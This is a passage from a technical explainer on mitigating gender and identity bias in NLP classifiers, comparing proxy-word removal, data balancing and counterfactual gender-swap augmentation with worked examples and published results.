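Panda and colleagues also tested D-Bias on a task where scrubbing fails completely: labelling comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not. Identity words are disproportionately common in toxic comments. The word "gay", for example, appears in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. A model trained on this data therefore tends to flag harmless comments that mention gay people. The test measures this with the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the model labels toxic, averaged over groups of comments that mention different identities.

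| Fine-tuning text | False positive rate, template sentences | False positive rate, real comments |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Scrubbing | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Random 30% of words | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| D-Bias | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The template sentences combine about 50 identity words with toxic and harmless phrases. Unmodified BERT classified almost every harmless sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic. With D-Bias, this error rate fell to about 30% for "homosexual". For "gay", the paper gives both 38% and about 18%, and either would be a drop of more than 60%.

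This is better evidence for targeting proxies than the biographies provide, because random masking did not help at all here. The words with the highest nPMI for "gay" included slurs, "homophobia" and "sexuality". Scrubbing hides "gay" during training but leaves these words in toxic comments, and BERT already associates them with "gay" from pre-training.

However, slurs are also strong evidence that a comment is toxic. On the real comments, average accuracy for comments mentioning the identity groups fell from 90.7% to 89.8% even though false alarms became rarer. The model must therefore have missed more abuse than before, at least for some groups. A moderator might accept this, but the missed comments insult people in the groups that D-Bias is supposed to help.

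### Removing 75 proxy words

Baksi and colleagues scrubbed their 75 words from biographies that no longer contained pronouns, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. They measured bias as women's TPR divided by men's. For pre-trained BERT, bias fell in every occupation. (Re-sampling the biographies to equalise the genders had made almost no difference in the same set-up.)

They also tried a different way of choosing the words. They computed the direction in embedding space along which pairs such as "he" and "she" typically differ, and scored each word by how far it lies along that direction. Scrubbing the words above a threshold reduced bias by nearly the same amount, which suggests that the result does not depend much on the exact list. They reported no accuracy for either version, so the experiment shows that removing proxies can reduce bias, but not how it affects accuracy.

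### Why removal destroys evidence

Some price is unavoidable when the attribute is associated with the label. In the invented corpus, 20% of surgeons and 90% of nurses are women. Take any text that reveals something about a person's occupation but differs in no other way between women and men. Then:

P(woman | text) = 0.2 × P(surgeon | text) + 0.9 × P(nurse | text) = 0.9 − 0.7 × P(surgeon | text)

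Stronger evidence that the subject of a text is a surgeon is also stronger evidence that the subject is a man. If the text leaves the chance that the subject is a woman at 55%, the share of women in the corpus, it must also leave the chance that the subject is a surgeon at 50%, the share of surgeons. Removing all information about gender from such a text would therefore remove all information about occupation too.

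To see what this does in practice, add one word to the corpus. Suppose that "operates" appears in the biographies of 80% of surgeons, equally often for women and men, and in no nurse's biography. Its nPMI with "he" is 0.50, well above the 0.27 that "children" has with "she". A threshold therefore deletes "operates" first:

| Deleted in addition to the pronouns | Accuracy | TPR gap for surgeons |
|---|---|---|
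| Nothing | 90% | 0 |
| "operates" (threshold 0.4) | 60.5% | −30 points |
| "operates" and "children" (threshold 0.2) | 50% | 0 |

When the classifier can use "operates", it recognises 80% of the surgeons of each gender without relying on "children". Deleting "operates" makes it fall back on the stereotype associated with "children", which reduces both accuracy and fairness. Deleting both words closes the gap between genders again, but only because the classifier can no longer tell surgeons from nurses.

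The remedy is to look for words that predict gender among people with the same label. Surgeons of both genders mention operating equally often, so this method would keep "operates". Female surgeons mention children four times as often as male surgeons, so it would delete "children", and the classifier would keep its 90% accuracy. Orgad and colleagues made this kind of comparison among nurses alone.

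This does not resolve the dilemma that "women's health" posed for scrubbing. "Midwife" and "emergency" distinguish female from male nurses, but both words are also good evidence that someone is a nurse.

### The trade-off in real applications

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much can be deleted from résumés without making a hiring model perform much worse. They used 709,000 résumés that applicants had sent to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's gender and whether the firm called the applicant back. To avoid mistaking differences between jobs for differences between genders, they matched each man's résumé with one from a woman who had similar skills, the same degree and field, and experience within two years of his.

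They trained BigBird, a language model for long documents, to predict gender after removing names, gendered words and hobbies. They then deleted its most predictive words in stages. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictive words deleted | AUC for gender |
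|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

More than 10,000 deletions removed much of the gender information, lowering the AUC for gender to about 0.7, without reducing the performance of a second model trained to predict callbacks. Further deletions, needed to hide gender almost completely, made that model perform worse.

The true trade-off could be better or worse than this, because Parasurama and Sedoc deleted words only from the test résumés and did not retrain either model. A retrained gender classifier would rely on substitutes for the missing words, so the AUC values are probably too low. A retrained screening model would also adapt, so the measured losses in screening performance may be too high.

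*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, the study of applicants to a medical residency, did include retraining. The researchers masked the ten most telling nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and trained the gender classifiers again. Their best model's macro F1, which gives both genders equal weight, fell only from 0.58 to 0.55, but 0.58 was already low, since random guessing scores about 0.5. The model's accuracy was 63%, while always answering "male" would have been right for 69% of the letters. Llama 2 fell to a macro F1 of 0.41, which is exactly the score of a model that always answers "male", so its drop may reflect failed training as much as missing clues. The words with most influence on the predictions included "research" and "leadership", which an admissions committee would want to read.

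Losing accuracy is easiest to accept when the labels themselves are biased. Parasurama and Sedoc's screening model learned to predict callbacks, so if recruiters favoured men, some of its accuracy came from reproducing that preference, and losing that part is a benefit. Consistent with this, scrubbing worked on synthetic CVs whose scores were deliberately biased.

Where the labels are correct, as with a person's actual occupation, lower accuracy means the model misclassifies more people. A developer might reasonably accept a 1.6-point loss, as with D-Bias, for a much smaller TPR gap. But the gap can also shrink because the model gets worse at recognising men's occupations, so each group's TPR matters as well as the difference between them.

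### What large language models can infer

Modern language models can infer gender without any training for it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and produced 4,000 variants that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. None contained a name. The models they asked to guess gender achieved F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98. For one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, the score rose as more clues became available:

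| Information about the applicant | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None of the added details | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.98 |

Ethnicity was even easier to infer, and languages alone were enough. When 18 models scored the résumés, they ranked men's above women's on average within all four ethnic groups. The gender differences were smaller than the differences between ethnic groups.

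These clues were deliberately stereotyped, with men building PCs and women baking pastries, so the scores measure what models can do with strong hints, not how often real résumés contain them. In the real résumés that Parasurama and Sedoc studied, removing hobbies barely changed the AUC for predicting gender. Hobbies are still an obvious thing to delete because they rarely matter for the job.

Other proxies are much harder to notice. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real applicant profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still tell whether the model had received a man's or a woman's name, with 88% accuracy for résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 67% for Qwen3-8B. It could barely tell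 whether the name had been German or Turkish.

Most of the gender signal came from a few near-synonyms. All three models used the neutral word "Fachkraft" (specialist) more often for women, and GPT-4o-mini used the gendered forms "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau" more often for men. The researchers had merged the gendered forms into a single neutral form but left "Fachkraft" as a separate word, so the choice between them still signalled gender. Replacing all three with one term would remove that signal without losing any other information about the applicant. This is the ideal case for proxy removal, but someone has to find the synonyms first.

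In some languages, deleting words does little to hide gender. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, collected stories and news articles written by 12 language models, deleted the main characters' names and directly gendered words, and trained a classifier to predict the characters' gender. In English, the classifier's AUC fell from nearly 1 to 0.63 for stories and 0.77 for news. In Chinese, it fell to 0.67 and 0.65. In French, it stayed at 0.99 and 0.96 because adjectives and participles agree with the gender of the person they describe, so a developer would have to rewrite the sentences to remove these cues.

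### Rewriting the text

Rewriting could in principle hide gender while preserving the meaning that deletion destroys, but results so far are mixed. *Beyond PII* (2025) tested whether personal attributes could still be inferred from short texts after a rewrite. ChatGPT's rewrites prevented the inference for 50% of the texts. Rescriber, a tool for redacting personal information, prevented it for 24% when it replaced the details it detected and 12% when it made them more general. Rewrites failed when they changed the wrong words. One participant dropped "career-wise" from a comment about an MBA but left "MBA" in place, so the writer's level of education remained obvious.

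*I Am No One* (2026) describes a more systematic approach to a related problem, hiding who wrote a text. A small language model describes an author's style from five samples, then rewrites the text to avoid that style. On one dataset, this lowered the F1 score of an authorship classifier from 66 to 26, while ordinary paraphrasing lowered it to 53. A method with a strict mathematical privacy guarantee lowered it to 7, but its output was nearly unreadable. Rewriting therefore also involves a trade-off between hiding information and preserving quality.

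Language models can also introduce the information that a developer wants to remove. *ProText* (2026) tested two models on tasks such as summarising and rewriting, and found them especially prone to assign a gender when the original text gave no explicit clue. The problem was subtler in the German résumés, where the models' choice of words depended on the applicant's name. A developer who uses a language model to neutralise biographies should therefore remove the names before giving the text to the model, and check the output for new pronouns.

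## Balancing: equalising groups within each label

A developer who deletes proxies must decide, for each word, whether hiding gender is worth losing evidence about the job. Balancing avoids that decision because it leaves every text intact and removes the association between gender and the label.

### Subsampling, oversampling and reweighting

In the invented corpus of 200 biographies, subsampling discards some of the 80 male surgeons and 90 female nurses, whereas oversampling repeats the 20 female surgeons and 10 male nurses. Reweighting uses every biography once but multiplies its loss (the penalty for a poor prediction, which training tries to reduce) by a weight. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the weight for label y and group g as:

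w(y, g) = P(Y = y) × P(Z = g) / P(Y = y, Z = g)

Each example's weight is the share of the corpus that its combination of label and group would have if label and group were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. Male nurses are 5% of the corpus but would be 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% if gender and occupation were unrelated, so each one gets a weight of 4.5.

These weights make women 55% of both occupations, their share of the whole corpus. A developer who wants women to be exactly half of each occupation can instead use 1 / (2 × P(Z = g | Y = y)). *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) compares this weighting with three others.

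| | Biographies | Weight for unrelated groups | Weighted total | Weight for equal groups | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 80 | 0.56 | 45 | 0.63 | 50 |
| Female surgeons | 20 | 2.75 | 55 | 2.50 | 50 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 4.50 | 45 | 5.00 | 50 |
| Female nurses | 90 | 0.61 | 55 | 0.56 | 50 |

### What should be equal

"Balanced" can describe three different targets, and one of them does nothing about the bias. A developer can equalise the groups overall, equalise them within each label, or give every combination of group and label (a cell) the same size. Subsampling the corpus to each target gives:

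| Target | Male surgeons | Female surgeons | Male nurses | Female nurses | Surgeons among texts with "she" | Surgeons among texts with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 18% | 89% |
| Equal groups overall | 80 | 16 | 10 | 74 | 18% | 89% |
| Equal groups within each label | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 67% | 67% |
| Equal cells | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

To equalise the groups overall, the developer discards 20 of the 110 women at random. This removes female surgeons and nurses in proportion, so "she" predicts nursing as strongly as before. A corpus of 100 male surgeons and 100 female nurses would also have equal numbers of men and women, even though it is completely stereotyped.

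Equalising the groups overall can still help when a model does badly on a group because the training data contains too few examples of that group. Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can generative AI-based data balancing mitigate unfairness issues in Machine Learning?*, tested this on tables of German credit records and Berkeley university admissions. They added synthetic records of women until there were as many women as men, and compared this with removing records of men. Adding synthetic records tended to give better fairness scores, but most differences were not statistically significant. Models trained only on synthetic records also did worse on real ones, so synthetic records cannot safely replace the originals.

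### Why "children" stops predicting the job

Equalising the groups within each label leaves 60 of the 200 biographies: 40 surgeons and 20 nurses. Fifteen of them mention children, and 10 of those 15 are about surgeons (8 women and 2 men). A biography containing "children" therefore has a 67% chance of being about a surgeon, the same as any biography in the subsample. The word is still evidence that the subject is a woman, but it no longer helps predict the subject's job.

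Oversampling has the same effect without discarding anything. It produces 340 biographies, 80 for each gender among surgeons and 90 for each among nurses. Of the 85 that mention children, 40 (47%) are about surgeons, again equal to the share of surgeons in the whole set. But each female surgeon now appears four times and each male nurse nine times, and the copies add no information. A large model may memorise the ten male nurses' employers or home towns instead of learning what male nurses have in common.

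Suppose again that "operates" appears in the biographies of 80% of surgeons of each gender and of no nurses. A classifier trained on the original corpus uses both this word and the pronoun. If a biography lacks "operates", the classifier labels a man as a surgeon, because 16 of the 26 such men are surgeons, but labels a woman as a nurse. After balancing, the pronoun no longer helps predict occupation, and the classifier labels anyone without "operates" as a nurse because that is the more likely occupation.

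| | Trained on the original corpus | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons recognised | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Female surgeons recognised | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Male nurses recognised | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Female nurses recognised | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Accuracy on the original corpus | 93% | 90% |
| Accuracy if all four cells were the same size | 70% | 90% |

Both TPR gaps disappear. The gap for surgeons closes only because the classifier recognises fewer male surgeons, while the gap for nurses closes because it now recognises male nurses it used to miss. Accuracy falls by 3 points on test data with the same imbalance as the original training data, where the stereotype was a useful shortcut, but rises by 20 points on balanced test data.

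### When balancing is not enough

"Children" became harmless because its frequency in the corpus depends only on gender. For a word w and a label y:

P(w | y) = P(woman | y) × P(w | woman, y) + P(man | y) × P(w | man, y)

Balancing makes P(woman | y) and P(man | y) the same for every label. If the rate at which women use the word is also the same in every occupation, and likewise for men, then the right-hand side is the same for every label and the word cannot help predict the label. If female nurses mentioned children more often than female surgeons did, mentions of children would still help predict nursing after balancing.

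Schrouff and colleagues prove a more general version with two requirements. Among people of the same gender, the features that reflect gender must be unrelated to the label and to the features relevant to it. Among people with the same label, the relevant features must be unrelated to gender. If both hold, the best predictor on the balanced data performs equally well however strongly gender and label are associated where it is deployed. The requirements are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still work when they are violated.

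The second requirement fails when women and men specialise differently within an occupation. Suppose that, after reweighting, each cell counts as 50 biographies, and that the word "paediatric" appears in those of 50% of female surgeons, 10% of male surgeons and 60% of nurses of either gender. The biographies with the word belong to 30 surgeons and 60 nurses, so a classifier with no better evidence labels them "nurse". Those without it belong to 70 surgeons and 40 nurses, so it labels them "surgeon". The classifier therefore recognises 45 of the 50 male surgeons but only 25 of the 50 female ones, a TPR gap of −40 points even though the data are perfectly balanced. Adding the pronoun would not change any of these decisions, but better evidence about the job, such as the word "operates", could fix the problem.

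Schrouff and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to show that balancing can succeed or fail. A network had to decide whether a digit was high or low, and red or blue noise at the top of each image stood in for the protected attribute. They tested every network on images in which the colour was unrelated to the correct answer.

| Training images | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
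|---|---|---|
| Colour strongly associated with the answer | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, with a second misleading mark | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, with a colour that depends on both the attribute and the digit | 67% | 0% |

In the third row, a green cross was also associated with the answer, and balancing on colour did not remove that association. In the fourth row, the colour carried information about the digit as well as the attribute, so it still predicted the answer after balancing. Real text probably contains both problems, since a biography has thousands of features and a developer balances on one.

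Balancing suits tasks where the label shapes the text, as a person's occupation shapes their biography. When the text shapes the label instead, as when readers rate how helpful a review is, balancing can create a new association between the attribute and the features that properly determine the label. Schrouff and colleagues added an artificial attribute to Amazon reviews and fine-tuned BERT to predict the helpfulness ratings. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 9% to 40%, but overall accuracy reached only 58%. A CV's text likewise shapes the score a recruiter gives it, so success with occupations may not carry over to hiring scores.

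### Results on biographies and tweets

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) compare the targets most directly in *Balancing out Bias*. They used BERT to convert the texts in Bias in Bios into numerical representations, then trained a small network on these to predict occupation. They kept BERT fixed, so the experiment tests how balancing affects a classifier, not a fully fine-tuned language model. The gaps below are root mean squares of the TPR gaps across the 28 occupations, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

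| Method | Target | Training examples | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Subsampling | equal groups overall | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Subsampling | equal groups within each label | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Subsampling | equal cells | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |
| Reweighting | equal groups overall | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Reweighting | equal groups within each label | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
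| Reweighting | equal cells | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |

Equalising the groups overall barely reduced the gap, as expected from the arithmetic. Equalising them within each label by subsampling removed about two-fifths of the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Most studies of scrubbing report a smaller reduction, although they used different models.

The poor result for reweighting within each label probably came from a problem in training rather than from the method itself. In theory, reweighting has the same target as subsampling and discards no data. Eshuijs and colleagues used the same weights, also with an unchanged BERT, and reached a gap of 7.1 with 80.1% accuracy, both better than with their version of subsampling (8.4 and 79.2%). Heavily weighted examples may make training unstable. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites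 earlier work which found that resampling outperforms reweighting when a network trains on small random batches, even though the two are statistically equivalent.

All three teams also used a set of 100,000 tweets. The label is whether the tweet is happy or sad, based on an emoji that the researchers then removed, and the protected attribute is race, inferred from whether the language resembles African American English or Standard American English. The training set is artificially skewed: 40% happy tweets in African American English, 10% happy in Standard American English, 10% sad in African American English and 40% sad in Standard American English. Because half of the tweets are happy, equalising the groups within each label also makes all four combinations of label and group the same size.

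| Study | No balancing: accuracy, gap | Subsampling: accuracy, gap | Reweighting: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 71.6%, 31.0 | 71.9%, 23.2 | 74.0%, 21.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | 72.1%, 40.2 | 76.2%, 15.0 | 76.2%, 14.7 |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | 72.3%, 38.1 | 75.4%, 10.4 | 75.5%, 11.4 |

Balancing improved accuracy on the tweets but reduced it on the biographies. Shen and colleagues suggest that balancing acts as regularisation, discouraging the model from relying on accidental patterns. A simpler explanation is that the test tweets are balanced while the test biographies are not. The invented classifier did the same, gaining 20 points on balanced test data and losing 3 on the original mix.

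A gap of between 10 and 23 points remains on the tweets, so equal numbers do not guarantee equal treatment. Han and colleagues also tried using six tweets that went against the stereotype for every four that fitted it. The gap fell from 21.5 to 11.3 with reweighting and from 23.2 to 11.8 with subsampling, with almost no loss of accuracy. The representations may already have contained an association between dialect and mood, which the uneven data offset. The right ratio depends on the model, and a developer can find it only by measuring the gaps.

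Two further experiments support the idea that balancing works by breaking the association between group and label, not by hiding the group. Both gave the classifier each person's group as an extra input, so scrubbing the text would have been pointless. Han and colleagues' network had a gap of 65.2 points when trained on the skewed tweets and 13.8 when trained with balanced weights, which was smaller than the gap of the balanced network without the extra input. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave a reweighted biography classifier each subject's gender, its gap rose by only 0.1 points.

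Balancing does not work everywhere, however: Baksi and colleagues, who fine-tuned all of BERT, saw almost no change after re-sampling.

### Adding harmless comments about identity groups

Developers can also balance a dataset by adding new examples. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, did this for a neural network that labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless. In their data, as in those used for D-Bias, "gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, which implies that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

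They listed 51 identity terms and identified those most overrepresented in toxic comments. For each one, they added harmless texts containing the term until the toxic share of texts with that term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. For "gay", the published percentages imply that roughly 3,200 extra texts were needed, since about 640 of the 127,820 comments contained the word and some 370 of those were toxic.

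Collecting so many harmless comments would have been expensive, so Dixon and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages in total and trained a control network with 4,620 random passages instead. They trained each version ten times.

The test consisted of 77,000 template sentences like those used to test D-Bias. Dixon and colleagues added up how far each identity term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The targeted passages reduced this total by 29%, while the random ones raised it by 5%. The corresponding total for missed toxic comments fell by 16%. On ordinary comments, the AUC fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

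The control makes this unusually clear evidence that the content of the added texts mattered, not just their number. Unlike D-Bias, the method also keeps slurs in the data. Much of the unevenness remained, though, and a word list handles terms such as "black" and "white" poorly because they have many other uses. The 29% comes from template sentences and may not carry over to real comments.

### The case against relying on balanced data

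The best-known objection to balancing comes from image recognition. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) resampled images so that each label occurred about equally often with women and with men, then measured amplification, which is how much more strongly a model's predictions were associated with gender than the true labels were. Models trained on the balanced data amplified the association as much as models trained on the unbalanced data. Wang and colleagues turned to adversarial training instead.

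Schrouff and colleagues attribute this failure to other factors that balancing doesn't change. In a photograph, these could be objects or settings that nobody labelled. If kitchens contain children more often than offices do, and women appear with children more often than men do, a model can connect women with cooking through the children, even when as many men as women are cooking. The children play the same role as the green cross in the digit experiment.

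The result shows that balanced data do not guarantee a fair model, but balancing may still help. The result also concerns amplification, which is a different measure from the TPR gap. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men are blond. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 31% to 67%, with an overall accuracy of 84%. On the tweets, too, balancing brought a large improvement but left a gap. Shen and colleagues conclude that imbalance caused most of the bias on the tweets, but they cite Wang and colleagues as a warning that balanced data can still produce biased predictions.

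Balancing also assumes that the labels are right. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses a theoretical case in which two groups are equally qualified but the data misrepresent one of them. It proves that reweighting can recover the best classifier if qualified members of that group are missing from the data, or if some of them are mislabelled. Reweighting can fail if both problems occur together.

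For example, suppose 100 of 400 female applicants are qualified, and men are qualified at the same 25% rate. Two-thirds of the unqualified women never enter the dataset, and recruiters wrongly reject half of the qualified ones. The dataset then has 200 women, 50 of them (25%) labelled as qualified. The data look balanced, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the qualified women have the wrong label. Blum and Stangl show that choosing the most accurate classifier among those with equal TPRs still succeeds under certain limits on noise and group size.

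### Lost data and changed label frequencies

Subsampling discards more data when the groups within a label are more uneven. Eshuijs and colleagues count 17,236 female and 1,735 male nurses in the full Bias in Bios dataset. Equalising them leaves 3,470 of the 18,971 nurses, or 18%. Among professors, who are more evenly split, it leaves 90%. This raises the ratio of professors to nurses from 6:1 to 31:1, so a model trained on the balanced data will predict "nurse" too rarely. The invented corpus changed in the same way, from equal numbers of surgeons and nurses to twice as many surgeons as nurses.

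A developer can also preserve the relative sizes of the occupations, but must then discard far more biographies. The counts suggest that Han and colleagues kept only 37,000 of their 257,000 biographies for this reason. Only equalising women and men within each occupation would have left roughly 190,000. But the full dataset has only 289 male dietitians, so a gender-balanced sample can include at most 578 of the 3,978 dietitians, or 14.5%. Preserving the relative sizes then means shrinking every occupation to 14.5%, which leaves about 37,000 biographies.

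Making all 56 cells the same size is worse still, because the smallest cell sets the size of the rest. That left 5,000 biographies and cut accuracy to 66.1%. Reweighting to the same target keeps the data but makes the weights very uneven, with one female DJ's biography counting as much as those of about 300 male professors. This weighting gave Eshuijs and colleagues their smallest gap, 6.1, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 72.1%.

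Losing data reduces performance most on rare occupations, and overall accuracy hides this, so Eshuijs and colleagues report macro F1, which counts every occupation equally. It fell from 73.8 to 68.1 with subsampling, but only to 71.7 with reweighting within each label. If training is stable, reweighting is therefore the better default for a dataset with many small groups. On the tweets, where every cell was large, the two methods performed about equally well.

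The problem grows when a developer balances more than one attribute. As Han and colleagues point out, k attributes with two values each produce 2^k groups. Suppose that one in five people in every cell of the invented corpus belongs to an ethnic minority. The corpus then has two male nurses and four female surgeons from the minority. Cutting all four groups within each occupation to the size of the smallest leaves 8 nurses and 16 surgeons out of 200 people. Oversampling would instead show the model each of the two minority male nurses 36 times, to match the 72 female nurses from the majority.

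### The need for attribute labels

Resampling and reweighting require the developer to know the protected attribute of everyone in the training data, though not of the people the model later assesses. Scrubbing needs only a list of words. Bias in Bios could infer gender from pronouns, and dialect stood in for race in the tweets, but many datasets offer no reliable clue. Guessing from names or language introduces errors, so the groups the developer balances differ from the real ones. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the groups mentioned in comments rather than the groups the commenters belonged to.

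Collecting the labels can also be illegal. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Gender is not on the list, so a developer can balance by gender under the ordinary rules for personal data. Balancing by ethnicity needs an exception, such as explicit consent.

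Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, use special-category data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively. Providers must also restrict access and reuse, not share the data with other parties, document why they needed the data, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

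The article covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes most filters for toxic comments. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a new Article 4a, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal extended the permission to organisations that deploy AI systems, and to systems and models outside the high-risk class, with similar safeguards. Anyone planning to balance by ethnicity or religion should check which wording is in force. They should also check whether synthetic examples would be enough, because the exception in Article 10(5) does not apply if they would.

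## Counterfactual augmentation: adding copies with gender swapped

Balancing has few examples to draw on when one group is rare, and repeating ten male nurses' biographies nine times each adds no new ones. Counterfactual augmentation makes new examples by editing existing ones. A female nurse's biography with "she" changed to "he" can serve as a male nurse's biography. The developer needs a list of gendered words but no record of anyone's gender.

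### The algorithm

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the method and gave it a general form. (Zhao and colleagues developed the same idea independently and combined it with placeholders for names.) It has four steps:

1. Compile a list of word pairs, such as he/she, father/mother and actor/actress.
2. Copy each training example and replace every listed word in the copy with its partner.
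3. Give the copy the same label as the original.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

If D is the set of examples (x, y) and c is the swap, the new training set is:

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

The third step assumes that gender doesn't affect the correct answer. This is true of occupations, since changing the pronoun doesn't change whether someone is a nurse. It would be false for a system that decides whom to screen for prostate cancer.

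The second step is harder than it looks, even in English. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so "her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him". A program cannot choose between them using only a list of word pairs. Lu and colleagues used part-of-speech tags, which distinguish the possessive "her" from the object "her". "His" is also ambiguous, because it becomes "her" before a noun and "hers" on its own.

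Lu and colleagues also left a gendered word unchanged when it referred to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth". They compared this grammar-aware swap with a plain one that replaces every listed word.

### Adding a copy or replacing the original

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a variant called counterfactual data substitution. For each document, the program either swaps all the gendered words or leaves them all unchanged, with equal probability, and keeps only the resulting version. Deciding once per document prevents a person from changing gender halfway through.

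Substitution is meant to avoid the odd statistics of a doubled corpus, in which almost every word occurs an even number of times and hardly any word occurs just once. These statistics could affect algorithms that learn from word frequencies. Substitution also keeps the corpus at its original size, even if a developer swaps words for several attributes in turn.

The drawback is some randomness. In the invented corpus of 200 biographies, each surgeon would have an even chance of ending up with "she". Surgeons would make up 50% of the "she" biographies on average, but the share would typically be off by three or four percentage points. With hundreds of thousands of biographies, the deviation would be negligible.

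Training only on swapped copies would reverse the stereotype. Of the 90 biographies with "she", 80 would be about surgeons.

### From 200 biographies to 400

Augmentation turns the 200 biographies into 400. Every surgeon now appears once with "he" and once with "she", and so does every nurse. The table shows the chance that a biography is about a surgeon:

| Words in the biography | Original 200 | Augmented 400 |
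|---|---|---|
| "she" | 20/110 = 18% | 100/200 = 50% |
| "he" | 80/90 = 89% | 100/200 = 50% |
| "children" | 16/53 = 30% | 32/106 = 30% |
| no "children" | 84/147 = 57% | 168/294 = 57% |
| "she" and "children" | 8/44 = 18% | 16/53 = 30% |
| "she" and no "children" | 12/66 = 18% | 84/147 = 57% |

The pronouns no longer help to predict the job, but "children" predicts it as well as before. When the program copies a female nurse's biography, it changes "she" to "he" but keeps the mention of her two children and the label "nurse", so "children" remains a sign of nursing. The last two rows show that the word has even become more useful, as it did after scrubbing. Among the biographies with "she", it now lowers the chance that the person is a surgeon from 57% to 30%.

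A classifier trained on the 400 biographies will therefore make the same predictions as one trained on scrubbed text, with the same TPR gap of −30 points for surgeons. Swapping the pronouns in every test biography will not change any of its predictions. Training has removed their dependence on the swapped words, but not on the other words associated with gender.

Augmentation still has two advantages over scrubbing. It leaves the sentences intact, and it trains the model on both pronouns with every label. Those examples are evidence that "she" is irrelevant to the job, so the developer does not have to scrub the texts the model receives in use. The scrubbed text that De-Arteaga and colleagues used to train their recurrent network contained no such evidence.

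Balancing neutralised the word "children" because it relied on real male nurses, who seldom mention children. Swapping gender instead creates male copies of the female nurses, and these mention children as often as the originals.

### A test that matches the training

Lu and colleagues measured bias with pairs of sentences that differed only in their pronouns. They put about 60 occupations into 20 templates, such as "The [OCCUPATION] ran because he was late", and made a second version of each sentence with "she". A coreference system scores each possible link between a pronoun and an occupation. The bias for an occupation is the average difference between its "he" and "she" scores, and the overall bias is the average size of these differences, ignoring their direction.

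They trained two coreference systems on 2,408 documents and a small language model on 36,718 sentences, about a fifth of which contained a gendered word. For the language model, they compared how probable each occupation was after phrases such as "He is a" and "She is a". Its bias scores are on a different scale from those of the coreference systems.

| Model | Training data | Bias | Performance |
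|---|---|---|---|
| First coreference system | Original | 3.00 | F1 67.2 |
| | Grammar-aware swap | 1.03 | F1 67.4 |
| Second coreference system | Original | 2.95 | F1 69.1 |
| | Grammar-aware swap | 0.93 | F1 69.0 |
| Language model | Original | 0.054 | Perplexity 83.4 |
| | Grammar-aware swap | 0.029 | Perplexity 84.0 |
| | Plain swap | 0.008 | Perplexity 83.6 |

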